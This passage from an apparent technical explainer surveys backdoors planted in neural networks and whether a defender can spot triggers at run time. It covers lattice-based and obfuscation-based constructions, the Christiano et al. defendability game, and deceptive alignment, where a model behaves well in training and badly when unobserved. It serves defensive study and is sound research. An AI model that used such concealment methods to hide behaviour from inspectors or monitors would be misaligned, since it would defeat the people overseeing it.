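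A detector that reads only activations will give x' the same score as x, apart from a tiny error. If it flags 1% of ordinary scans, it will flag about 1% of the triggers made from them. This follows from the arithmetic alone and doesn't depend on any lattice problem being hard, so neither unlimited computing power nor knowing z would help the detector. In theory, activations recorded to thousands of digits would determine a whole-number input, but no real system keeps them to that precision.

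Mechanistic anomaly detection would find nothing here, because the network processes the trigger just as it processes an honest scan. The information needed to tell them apart is in the input but not in the activations.

### Subtracting the photo on file

The bank does have the input, and in a matching system it usually has x as well, because x is the scan on file. Bogdanov and colleagues don't discuss run-time detection, so what follows is a calculation from their definitions. For the difference v = x' − x between the new scan and the stored one, the bank computes

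T = ‖Av‖² / (m‖v‖²).

This is the statistic that exposed triggers in the random ReLU network, applied to the difference between two inputs instead of a single input. For two honest scans, T is 1 ± 0.045 when A has 1,000 rows, however similar the scans are, as long as nobody chose them by looking at A. Fewer than one honest pair in 10⁴⁰ would give a value below 0.5, so the bank could compare every new scan with every stored one and expect no false alarms.

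If the new scan is a trigger, v is z or a multiple of it, and T is practically zero. The bank can get the key by subtraction, as with random Fourier features, and confirm it with one matrix product.

An attacker who has the weights but not the key can also lower T, though not nearly as far. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that builds a sign vector one entry at a time, choosing whichever sign keeps the running total shorter. In the example it would reach a T of about 0.0004, and allowing changes of up to 255 levels might lower that to about 10⁻⁸. The real key would give less than 10⁻¹⁵ even with 32-bit weights. A moderately low T shows that somebody crafted the scan, and an extremely low one points to whoever generated A. The key is valuable to Snoogle because it makes T so low, but a T that low also makes a single colliding pair strong evidence against Snoogle.

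### When the original isn't on file

If the bank has never seen x, it has nothing exact to subtract, but it can estimate x by smoothing the scan it received. Subtracting the smoothed copy leaves the fine detail of the real photo plus most of cz. Suppose the detail has a standard deviation of σ per pixel and smoothing removes none of cz. Multiplying by A cancels the cz part, so the average value of T is

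σ² / (σ² + c²).

When c = σ/2, T is 0.8, about 4.5 standard deviations below the value for an honest scan. A trigger with enough noise to hide the photo gives a T close to zero, while an honest scan with equally heavy noise still gives about 1.

Triggers become harder to recognise as they get fainter, until recognising them is practically impossible. If the detail in each pixel is an independent Gaussian, adding cz shifts the distribution of scans by a total variation distance of about 0.4c√n/σ. With a million pixels and c = σ/10,000, that distance is 0.04. The planted matrix is also statistically close to a clean one, so even a detector with access to the model, the trigger and unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage.

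A backdoor can therefore stay hidden when its trigger arrives, but this trigger is useless. It changes each pixel by only one ten-thousandth of the photo's natural variation, so it doesn't matter that the two versions match. An 8-bit photo can't contain such a trigger, because its pixel values can't change by less than one level out of 256. For values of c between σ/10,000 and σ/2, it is unknown whether an efficient detector exists.

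Once the bank has recovered z from any one pair, it can search later scans for z directly. With c = 1 and σ = 20, T would be almost exactly 1, but projecting the detail onto z would give a signal of about 50 standard deviations.

### The Fashion-MNIST network

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding model for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer is a fixed 256-by-784 matrix. The later layers use leaky ReLU, and a penalty during training keeps their distortion low.

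A linear classifier that used the embeddings was right on about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow the network to learn something useful. To make the change visible, a scaled-up z was added to images whose brightness range had first been narrowed to keep every pixel in bounds. This reduced the accuracy to about 86.5%. In the paper's illustration, a picture of an ankle boot and its backdoored version have much closer embeddings than two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

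The theorem guarantees little for a network this small. With 784 inputs and 256 rows, 2^(n/m) is about 8, while √(nm) is 448, so the guaranteed strength is far below 1. The statistical bound is also weak, since √(m/n) is 0.57. If Az is tiny, an inspector who adds up the squared weights should have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the precise distance for particular sizes to future work.

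### Searching for collisions without the key

They also tested how closely four algorithms could match the planted vector in a single-layer network. The size of κ does not affect three of them: taking the shortest column of A, choosing one sign at a time, and rounding a solution of Av = 0. The results for the last two are the best of 100 runs. The table gives the normalised length of Az for 100 inputs, and a smaller value means a closer collision.

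| Rows in A | Planted vector | Shortest column | One sign at a time | Rounded solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector outperforms the best alternative by a factor of 200 to 400 million. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly a billion.

The fourth algorithm, LLL, is a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, and it recovers z if κ is too small. In tests with 10 inputs for every 3 rows, and at most 50 inputs, it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10⁻⁵ for m = 15 rows. They expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices.

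These results don't support the statistical guarantee, because the planted κ is far too small. With 10 rows and a κ of 10⁻⁹, fewer than one clean matrix in 10⁶⁰ would contain such a vector by chance. An inspector with unlimited time who found the vector would know that Snoogle had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor isn't statistically hidden when κ is very small, but think it plausible that efficient inspectors still can't tell backdoored matrices from clean ones.

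The matrices are also small for a test of computational hardness. As with the small random Fourier features networks, sieving may be able to solve a lattice problem in 100 dimensions, so a stronger lattice algorithm than LLL might find z. The rows of a backdoored matrix all passed a test of normality, but that test measures the spread of entries within each row and would not detect a direction that balances every row.

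### The key as proof of ownership

A trainer can also reveal z to prove that a model is theirs. In Theorem 1 of Bogdanov and colleagues, anyone can check the claim by running the model on z and on an all-zero input, and the claim is valid if the two outputs are close enough. The check needs only two queries and no access to the weights, and no efficient impostor can produce a vector that passes.

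This is also a run-time test for one trigger, z, which Snoogle gets by adding its key to an all-zero input. The test works without a file of past scans because everyone knows the original input.

The check establishes only who generated A. Someone else could copy that layer and train new later layers on top of it, and the original trainer's z would still pass. Once the trainer reveals z, it no longer works as proof, because anyone who has seen it can make the same claim. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs instead, which would let the trainer show that they know a valid z without disclosing it.

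## When a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives

In most of the constructions so far, the bank could recognise a trigger strong enough to be useful, but only with a test designed for that backdoor. Christiano and colleagues find a defence for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It works against every attacker, including one who knows the defence in advance. Their proofs assume that the trigger is a random ordinary input, which Snoogle's triggers are not.

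### The game

The game concerns a class F of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each model takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker picks a distribution D over inputs and an original model f from F.
2. A trigger x* comes up at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored model f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
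4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one, or if the attacker's f* broke the rules.

The defender has the full description of the model it received. It can also collect more inputs from D and observe the model's outputs on them. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, and a win rate of 98.5% corresponds to an advantage of 0.97.

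This is the run-time comparison of (h, x) with (h̃, x'), but the attacker must also use a random ordinary input as the trigger and make the backdoored model match one particular clean model almost everywhere.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues use a simple class of models to show what goes wrong without the first rule. Each model outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. With 20-bit inputs, the class contains about a million models. Suppose every input is equally likely under D.

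If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could pick the f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input b. This would in effect remove a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f*. The two models disagree only on x* and b, or about two inputs in a million. In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender receives a model that answers 1 on one random input, along with a second, unrelated random input, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can't tell the cases apart.

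Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f before x* comes up. That f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1 and lose only about one game in a million.

### VC dimension and Theorem 4.1

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of models is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some model in the class gives those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

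A rule that approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff can approve or refuse any single applicant, depending on the cutoff. But no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer one, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1. Linear classifiers with d coordinates and an adjustable threshold have a VC dimension of d + 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's post about the paper.

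Under Theorem 4.1, the best win rate for a defender with unlimited computing time is 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε), or 1/2 if that is larger, where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every game exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). For a class of VC dimension d, the full proof places the best win rate between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, with 1/2 replacing either bound that falls below it.

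The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of these inputs probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and chooses an f that labels the d − 1 inputs at random. If x* is among those d − 1 inputs, the attacker flips the label of x* and keeps the other labels, which is possible because the class shatters the set. Flipping one label of a random labelling gives another random labelling, so the defender can only guess. This happens with probability (d − 1)ε, and the guess is wrong half the time.

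A small ε makes the backdoor harder to find by testing, but it helps the defender at run time. By then the defender already has the trigger and still needs the answer that f would have given. The rarer the backdoor is, the more the defender can learn about f from the model's other answers.

### Predict and vote

The defender predicts f's answer on the live input and compares it with the model's answer. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had already shown how to predict a model's answer on a new random input from m − 1 labelled examples, with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender can label the examples by running the model it received.

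A larger m makes the prediction more accurate but also raises the risk that the examples include an input on which f* differs from f. Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε). They repeat the prediction using many separate batches of examples, and reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the model's answer.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoored model disagrees with the original on at most one input in a million. Then m is 200,001, and each prediction uses a batch of 200,000 examples. The chance that a batch contains an input on which the models disagree is at most 20%. When it contains no such input, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time.

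Voting corrects for the contaminated batches, because the batches are independent. With 2,000 batches, the chance that a quarter or more are contaminated is less than 1 in 20,000. Voting may not help with prediction errors, because an input that is hard to predict from one batch may be hard to predict from all of them. Allowing for this, the proof bounds false alarms at 1% and missed triggers at about 2%, which gives a win rate of about 98.5%.

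To get these guarantees, the example needs 400 million labelled inputs, and the prediction method takes exponential time. A 1% false-alarm rate is also high for a bank. If one application in 10,000 were a trigger, the bank might flag about 100 honest customers for every trigger it caught.

For a large network with a VC dimension of a billion, the defence is guaranteed to beat guessing only if the backdoored model disagrees with the original on fewer than one input in 30 billion. In its post, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, but argues that the defence should work better than the theory predicts wherever learning does.

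The paper's Appendix A gives an alternative that doesn't relearn the model from examples. The defender picks a random model h from the neighbourhood of the one it received. The probability of picking a model falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the received one. The defender rejects the live input if h and the received model disagree on it. The neighbourhood must be small enough that its models mostly agree with f, yet large enough that it hardly matters whether f or f* is at the centre. The guarantee is only a logarithmic factor worse than the one for voting. The defender can also estimate the method's accuracy from the model it received, without relying on the worst case for the whole class.

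### The efficient version

A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), for some polynomial p. Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable (Christiano and colleagues, Corollary 5.2).

"Learnable" here refers to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner receives examples labelled by an unknown model in the class. It must output, with high probability, a model whose error is below any chosen level, whatever the distribution of inputs. An efficient learner does this in polynomial time.

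The defender again predicts and votes, this time using the PAC learner to make the predictions. To win 99% of games, it sets the learner's target error to about 0.08%, trains 922 models on separate batches, and rejects if most of them disagree with the model it received on the incoming input. This works if ε is small enough that a batch of the size the learner needs will usually contain no input on which f* and f differ.

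Linear classifiers, for example, are efficiently learnable, so a bank that chose the hidden layer itself and let Snoogle fit only the output weights would have an efficient defence against random triggers. But in the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle tampers with the hidden layer.

The converse fails because a defender has the model's description, whereas a learner has only examples. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a class of 2ⁿ random functions, one for each n-bit key. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by accepting every time.

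The defender wins here only because the attacker has no allowed way to change the answer on x*. The proof therefore extends the class so that each function can have one exceptional input, with that input and its answer written into the function's description. The attacker can now always change the answer on x*, but the defender only has to check whether the live input is the exception. The extended class is still not efficiently learnable.

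In the proof, every program has access to a random oracle, a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary one-way functions would suffice instead. They leave open whether any natural class is defendable but not learnable, and their candidate is the class of Boolean circuits whose depth grows logarithmically. They prove that polynomial-size circuits of any depth have no efficient defence if certain cryptographic tools exist.

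### Counting the questions in a decision tree

Their best example of defence without learning uses decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, using each bit's value to choose which bit to check next, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Its size s is its number of leaves. For this result, D must make all n-bit inputs equally likely.

The defender counts the number k of different bits the tree checks on the live input, and rejects the input if 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s. For a tree with s = 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects the input if the tree checks 17 or more different bits.

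False alarms are rare because a random input reaches any given leaf at depth 17 with probability 2⁻¹⁷, which is below 1 in 100,000. The tree has at most 1,000 leaves, so the total chance of reaching any leaf that deep is below 1%.

The rule catches triggers as long as ε is below δ²/s², which is one in 10 billion here. Because x* is random, the original tree probably needs at most 16 checks to decide it. Any input that matches x* on every bit either tree checks for x* gets the same two outputs as x*, so the trees disagree on it too. If the backdoored tree also needed only 16 checks, these inputs would make up at least 2⁻³² of the total, or about one in 4 billion, which is more than ε. The backdoored tree therefore has to check at least 18 bits, and the defender rejects x*.

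The defence takes about as much computation as running the tree once. It uses no examples, while the known learning algorithms need many. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone.

The proof assumes that the bits are independent, but the bits of a loan application are not. An application from an honest customer in unusual circumstances might also follow a long path through the tree.

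### Reading the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because it examines how the model computed its answer instead of predicting what the answer should have been. The tests that caught Snoogle's triggers in the signature, random ReLU and random Fourier features constructions are similar. They check the accept bit, the variance along the live input and the signs of the features, respectively, without needing a second model. But the bank has to know which structure to look for, and nobody has proved that these tests work against every attacker in a broad class.

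An example by Thomas Read shows how a mechanistic test can fail. Take a formula with four input bits that outputs x₃ AND x₄. The backdoored version is

((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃

where writing two terms side by side means AND. It gives a different answer only on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The same pattern extends to n bits, and the two formulas still differ on just one input.

On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, however large n is. A defender therefore can't recognise the trigger by checking whether any single gate receives a rare combination.

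The four-bit formula is equivalent to x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃. Written this way, it has a separate part, x₁x₂x₃, that only activates the backdoor. For 30 bits, the corresponding part outputs 1 on about one random input in 540 million, so the trigger stands out at once. A detector that reads a model's activations may likewise have to rewrite the computation in the right form before the trigger looks unusual.

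### Triggers made from ordinary inputs

The game's theorems do not apply directly to Snoogle's triggers, because these are altered applications rather than random draws from D. The defender's predictions are accurate on average over ordinary inputs but could all be wrong on altered ones.

The theorem doesn't cover the signature backdoor when Snoogle adds a signature to a random ordinary application after it is drawn. The original and backdoored models agree on practically every ordinary input, so ε is tiny, which should favour the defender. But in the game, x* is the application as drawn, with no valid signature. The backdoored model gives the original answer on x*, so the attacker would forfeit for failing to change it.

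Widening D to include altered inputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of D consists of ordinary applications and the other half of applications shifted by a random vector of the same length as the random Fourier features key. The trigger is then a typical member of D. But two separately trained networks give unrelated answers on the shifted half, so they disagree on about a quarter of all inputs. That makes ε about 0.25, which is too large for Theorem 4.1 to give a useful guarantee.

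A full defence against altered inputs needs a guarantee for every input, not just random ones. The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) define such a guarantee. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) establishes such guarantees when the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Its method replaces the model's answer without deciding whether the input is a trigger.

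### Retraining a clean model

The bank could still try the practical version of predict-and-vote by training its own classifier on its archive and flagging any application on which the two classifiers disagree. The comparisons below, derived from the published definitions, show that what this reveals depends on the construction.

Training a new classifier on the archive should work well against the signature backdoor. The archive contains no signed applications, so the new classifier won't learn to check for a signature. A signature in the low-order bits of a scanned payslip should hardly affect its answer, so it would refuse the loan that Snoogle's classifier approves.

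Comparing answers is much weaker against random Fourier features. In the example with 64 coordinates, the key moves an application so far that a new network's answer is a coin toss. The new network therefore disagrees with Snoogle's on about half of the triggers and about half of the honest applications that are equally far from the archive. Comparing answers can't separate the triggers from those honest applications, though the consistency test can.

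If the bank tried to save money by keeping Snoogle's hidden layer and retraining only the output weights, the new classifier would have the same backdoor, because the key reverses every feature regardless of the output weights. The two classifiers would agree on the trigger, and the bank would be falsely reassured.

Comparing networks' answers is almost useless for the random ReLU network. On inputs of length 1, the decisions of a network without a backdoor depend mostly on its random weights, so two such networks often give different answers for the same ordinary customer. The variance test works on the random ReLU network because it uses the weights directly.

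The photo-matching backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is a better case. Snoogle's first layer maps its secret vector to nearly zero, but a fresh random layer would not. Changing each pixel by 50 brightness levels would shift each output of the fresh layer by about 50,000. The bank's new model would then classify the two scans as a mismatch, while Snoogle's classifies them as a match. But the bank needs the original scan for this comparison, and with that scan it can recover the key by subtraction, without retraining.

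Some triggers also fool clean models, as most of Eggen and colleagues' altered automobile images did. Comparing a suspect model's outputs with a clean model's would miss nearly all of those. It would catch nearly every trigger that worked for their pair of blood-cell types, where the triggers never fooled the clean model.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that Snoogle cheated. If two honest classifiers disagreed on 5% of applications and one application in 10,000 were a trigger, the bank would flag about 500 honest customers for each trigger. The bank would also have to train a second model, which it hired Snoogle to avoid.

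### Deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied the game because of a different worry, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might behave well when it finds signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. In this analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, D is the training distribution and x* is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. The adversary corresponds to the training process rather than an outside attacker.

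Theorem 4.1 gives some reason for optimism about detection. In its post, the Alignment Research Center argues that if ε were large compared with 1/VC(F), the bad behaviour would appear often enough during training to be removed. Any bad behaviour that survives should therefore be rare enough to detect, at least with unlimited computing time.

But the researchers doubt that their own defence would carry over to deceptive models. It works because a fresh batch of examples probably misses a random trigger, and a deceptive model's trigger wouldn't be random, since the model would reason about when to misbehave. If ordinary training produced the deception, retraining might also produce it again. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might find the part of the model that recognises whether it is in training, though they say they have few examples of such defences.

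Hilton (2024), in a talk also called *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, draws a practical lesson from the negative result for circuits. A defender with the attacker's secret key could detect that backdoor, so knowing how a model was built can make up for the model being hard to read. Hilton suggests examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when a backdoor enters.

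### Work that builds on the game

Kaneko argues that the negative result depends on letting the attacker choose the backdoored function directly. An attacker who can only poison training labels can install only rules that an efficient algorithm can learn, so the barrier that protects backdoors in general circuits doesn't arise.

Kaneko's defender has labelled examples of triggers, while the defender in the game has one suspicious input and no labels. Kaneko offsets this advantage by letting the attacker choose a distribution full of inputs that carry the trigger pattern, so triggers no longer have to resemble ordinary data.

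One of Kaneko's experiments compared how many examples the attacker and the defender needed. The trigger was any text that contained all of k chosen strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tested sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest that reduced the error to 5%. The defender's typical requirement either equalled the attacker's or was one step higher, such as 3,000 examples instead of 1,000.

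Real defenders have to find their own triggers. Kaneko tested this by using Piccolo, an existing trigger-reconstruction method, to propose inputs and labelling them by the backdoored model's behaviour. With one or two strings, this was no harder than using correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more. At ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The hard part was collecting representative triggers, which matters for a bank that has seen only one trigger.

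The Alignment Research Center has since turned to the theory that a mechanistic defence would need. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that when a circuit has a property far too unlikely to arise by chance, a short piece of advice can point to the structure responsible. An efficient algorithm could check this advice, and would almost never accept any for a random circuit. A detector could use such advice to judge whether a model reached an answer in the usual way. But the conjecture covers only whether the advice exists, so a defender might still have no efficient way to find it.

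A working detector of this kind still seems distant. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher also expects that analysing a finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, because an adversary could obfuscate its weights. The Center plans instead to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms.

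## Obfuscated backdoors that stay hidden at their own trigger

Christiano and colleagues also prove that, for general circuits, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient defender will notice, even with the whole program, the trigger and every value the program computes on it. The proof combines a tool that hides how a program works with one that removes a single answer from a random-looking function. Another group has used the first tool to hide backdoors in neural networks. However, their proof covers only inspection of the model, and a bank could recognise their triggers by changing a few digits.

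### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is hard to understand. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proposed a precise version called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It applies to Boolean circuits, in which AND, OR and NOT gates pass 0s and 1s along wires. An efficient obfuscator iO must meet two conditions:

- iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
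- If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁).

For example, "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" and "a AND (b OR c)" always give the same output. The second has one gate fewer, so its author matches the sizes by adding a gate that does nothing. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently work out which formula the author started from, even with both formulas in front of them, because the condition covers every such pair.

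iO doesn't promise to hide any particular secret inside a program. A cryptographer who wants to hide one has to find a second program that lacks the secret but gives the same output on every input. If the two programs differ on even one input, the definition guarantees nothing about them.

### Puncturable pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function uses a short secret key K to map each input to an output, and the outputs look random to anyone without K. In this proof, the function C_K maps n bits to one bit.

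The standard way to build one uses a tree. A pseudorandom generator turns the key into two seeds, and the first bit of the input picks one of them. The generator turns that seed into two more, the second bit picks one of those, and so on until every input bit has been used. The final seed gives the output.

To puncture the key at an input x*, the key holder deletes every seed on the path to x* and keeps the n seeds that branch off it. If inputs have three bits and x* is 101, the key holder keeps the seeds for 0, 11 and 100, which lead to the seven other inputs. Anyone with the punctured key can compute the function everywhere except at x*, and C_K(x*) looks like a random bit to them. This construction needs only one-way functions.

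### A circuit with one wrong answer

In the run-time game, the attacker commits to a clean model f, sees a random trigger x*, and then builds a backdoored model f* that gives the opposite answer on x*. Theorem 5.5 of Christiano and colleagues assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. It shows that, for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, every efficient defender faces some attacker against which it cannot do noticeably better than guessing.

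The attacker in the proof makes all n-bit inputs equally likely, picks a random key K and sets f = iO(C_K). Once x* is known, the attacker writes a new program that stores x*, the key punctured at x*, and the bit 1 − C_K(x*). The program returns the stored bit on x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. Obfuscating this program gives f*, which has the smallest difference from f that the rules allow, since the two differ only at x*, one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

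The defender has to tell (f, x) from (f*, x*). The proof turns the first pair into the second through a chain of small changes and shows that no efficient defender can detect any of them.

| What the defender receives | Why the change from the row above goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Obfuscated C_K and an ordinary input x | (Starting point) |
| Obfuscated C_K and the trigger x* | x* is also a random input, so nothing has changed |
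| Obfuscated punctured program storing the correct bit C_K(x*), and x* | iO: both programs compute the same function |
| The same program storing a random bit, and x* | Puncturing: C_K(x*) looks random without K |
| The same program with the random bit flipped, and x* | A flipped coin toss is still a coin toss |
| The same program storing 1 − C_K(x*), and x* | Puncturing again |

In the third row, which is the important one, the attacker has completely changed how the program handles x* but not its output, so iO applies. The two programs must also be the same size, which the attacker can arrange by padding C_K with useless gates. Knowing x* doesn't help the defender, since iO hides the difference even from someone who has both original programs.

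From there on, the answer on x* changes, so iO no longer applies and the argument relies on puncturing instead. Consider someone who has only the punctured key, x* and a bit that is either C_K(x*) or random. They could write the program with that bit in it, obfuscate it, and run a defender on the result. If the defender could tell the third row from the fourth, its output would reveal which kind of bit they had, and puncturing rules that out. The obfuscator must be efficient because this person has to run it.

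Only three of the changes give a defender any advantage. If each gives at most 2⁻⁴⁰, the total advantage is at most 3 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about three in a trillion.

A defender with unlimited time would still win. It could try all 2ⁿ keys until it found one whose function matched the program on every input except perhaps the live one, then compare the function's answer with the program's on the live input.

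### Reading every wire

The theorem is about circuits, but it also applies to neural networks. A ReLU network can copy a circuit gate by gate, computing a AND b as ReLU(a + b − 1) and NOT a as 1 − a. The circuit's wire values become the network's activations. Anyone can do this translation efficiently, so it can't make the two pairs easier to tell apart.

Before obfuscation, the backdoored program would be easy to catch. Some part of it compares the input with x* and outputs 1 only when they match. A defender could list the wires that had never carried a 1 on ordinary inputs and watch for a 1 on any of them, just as the bank could watch for the accept bit in the signature backdoor.

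Obfuscation defeats this test. The program in the third row of the table contains the same comparison, which also fires on x*, while the program in the second row contains no comparison. A defender who could detect any trace of the comparison firing, in one wire or in a pattern across thousands, could tell the two programs apart, which would break iO.

The same goes for a defender who trains a classifier on the wire values from x* and a million ordinary inputs, because the whole procedure is still one efficient algorithm.

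This is a hard case for mechanistic anomaly detection. The attacker wrote a program that handles x* by a different mechanism. The defender has the circuit containing that mechanism, but no efficient analysis can find it.

### A shared secret that doesn't show

In the random ReLU network, the random Fourier features network and the photo-matching model, the trigger is usually detectable because it contains the key that shaped the weights.

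Here, too, the trigger and the program share information, because the attacker wrote x* into f*. The defender even knows exactly what to look for, but obfuscation stops the defender from confirming that f* contains x*.

The trigger also looks ordinary by itself. It arose at random rather than by adding a vector to an original input, so there is no added vector to find. The bit-flip test also fails, because flipping one bit of x* gives an unrelated pseudorandom answer, as it does at every other input.

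So a backdoor can stay hidden from an efficient defender who has the model, the trigger and the activations. This trigger reverses the model's answer, while the photo-matching triggers could stay hidden only when they were too faint to have much effect.

This requires the attacker to know the trigger before building the model. Snoogle would need the customer's exact application in advance, and couldn't "clean" a new one after delivering the model. Since a key can be punctured at several inputs, Snoogle could presumably prepare a list of customers, but it couldn't change the list once the bank had the model.

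### What the proof depends on

The clean function in the proof is useless as a classifier. Its answers are pseudorandom, so they don't predict whether anyone will repay a loan. The proof depends on this pseudorandomness because it keeps the defender from knowing the right answer on x*.

Suppose the bank had its own classifier, which matched f on 95% of ordinary applications, and flagged every application on which the delivered model disagreed with it. Because x* is a random ordinary application and f* gives the opposite answer to f, the bank would catch about 95% of triggers and wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary applications, an advantage of 0.9. The backdoor can stay hidden only if nobody can predict f(x*) noticeably better than chance, but a bank buys a classifier because its decisions follow patterns in the data.

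Some real decisions, such as those on borderline customers, are close to coin tosses. Snoogle might let an obfuscated pseudorandom function make those decisions and hide a backdoor among them. Nobody seems to have worked this out, and Snoogle would gain less from it because a borderline customer already had a fair chance of approval.

The proof also depends on K staying secret, because a defender who had it could compute C_K(x*) and see that the program's answer was wrong.

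Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense that nobody can follow what it does. The theorem doesn't apply to that kind of obscurity, which better tools might overcome.

An attacker also couldn't use the construction today. PSE, an Ethereum research group trying to build a usable obfuscator, set a goal of obfuscating programs with 64 or more input bits by the third quarter of 2026, which its roadmap describes as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. Sixty-four bits is enough for eight characters of text, but even a tiny CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits.

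### A backdoor for any network

The attack on circuits needs a meaningless function and a trigger known in advance. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, describes a backdoor that needs neither. It works on networks trained in any way, and the key holder can turn any input into a trigger after delivery.

The construction assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their models. An honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit C, applies iO and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest one does the same but alters the circuit just before obfuscating it.

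The alteration uses the low-order bits of the input, which hardly affect the answer. The altered circuit C̃ reads some of them as a possible seed for a pseudorandom generator and the rest as a possible digital signature on the high-order bits. It makes two checks:

- whether the generator turns the seed into a particular string stored in the circuit
- whether the signature is valid.

If the input passes both checks, C̃ gives the output Snoogle wants. Otherwise, it gives the output of C. Snoogle made the stored string by running the generator on a secret seed s*, so it can pass the first check by writing s* into the input. It passes the second with its signing key.

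The seed check makes the backdoor undetectable, and the signature makes it non-replicable. Without the signature, anyone who saw one trigger could copy s* into other inputs.

### What Theorem 10 compares

The central result (Theorem 10) is that, if secure generators and iO exist, no efficient algorithm can distinguish iO(C) from iO(C̃) with more than negligible advantage. The algorithm receives a single obfuscated circuit, but not s*, the signing key, or a trigger.

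Theorem 12 extends this to networks. The honest obfuscated network and the backdoored one are white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues, like Goldwasser and colleagues, define white-box undetectability by comparing only the two models.

The proof has two steps. Suppose s* has 128 bits, so the stored string has 256. The first step replaces the stored string with 256 truly random bits. An inspector can't notice the change because the generator's output looks random. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed produces the random string is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

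When no seed matches, no input can pass the check, so the altered circuit computes exactly the same function as C. The second step uses iO to conclude that nobody can tell the two circuits apart after obfuscation.

A signature check alone couldn't serve this purpose. Valid signatures always exist, even though only the key holder can find them, so a circuit with a working signature check differs from C on some inputs, and iO doesn't directly cover circuits that differ.

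### The same proof with a trigger in hand

Once the bank has a trigger, both steps fail. The first fails because the trigger's low-order bits contain the seed s*, and a generator's output looks random only to people who don't have the seed.

The second step replaces the altered circuit with C, which is safe only if the two agree on every input the bank can try. But they differ on the trigger, which the bank can run the model on, and iO gives no guarantee for circuits that differ on any input.

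Christiano and colleagues face the same difficulty, since their f and f* also differ on the trigger x*. Their backdoor stays hidden there because the clean answer on x* looks random, so a wrong answer is as believable as a right one. That argument doesn't apply to Kalavasis and colleagues, who start from a trained network whose answers are meant to be predictable.

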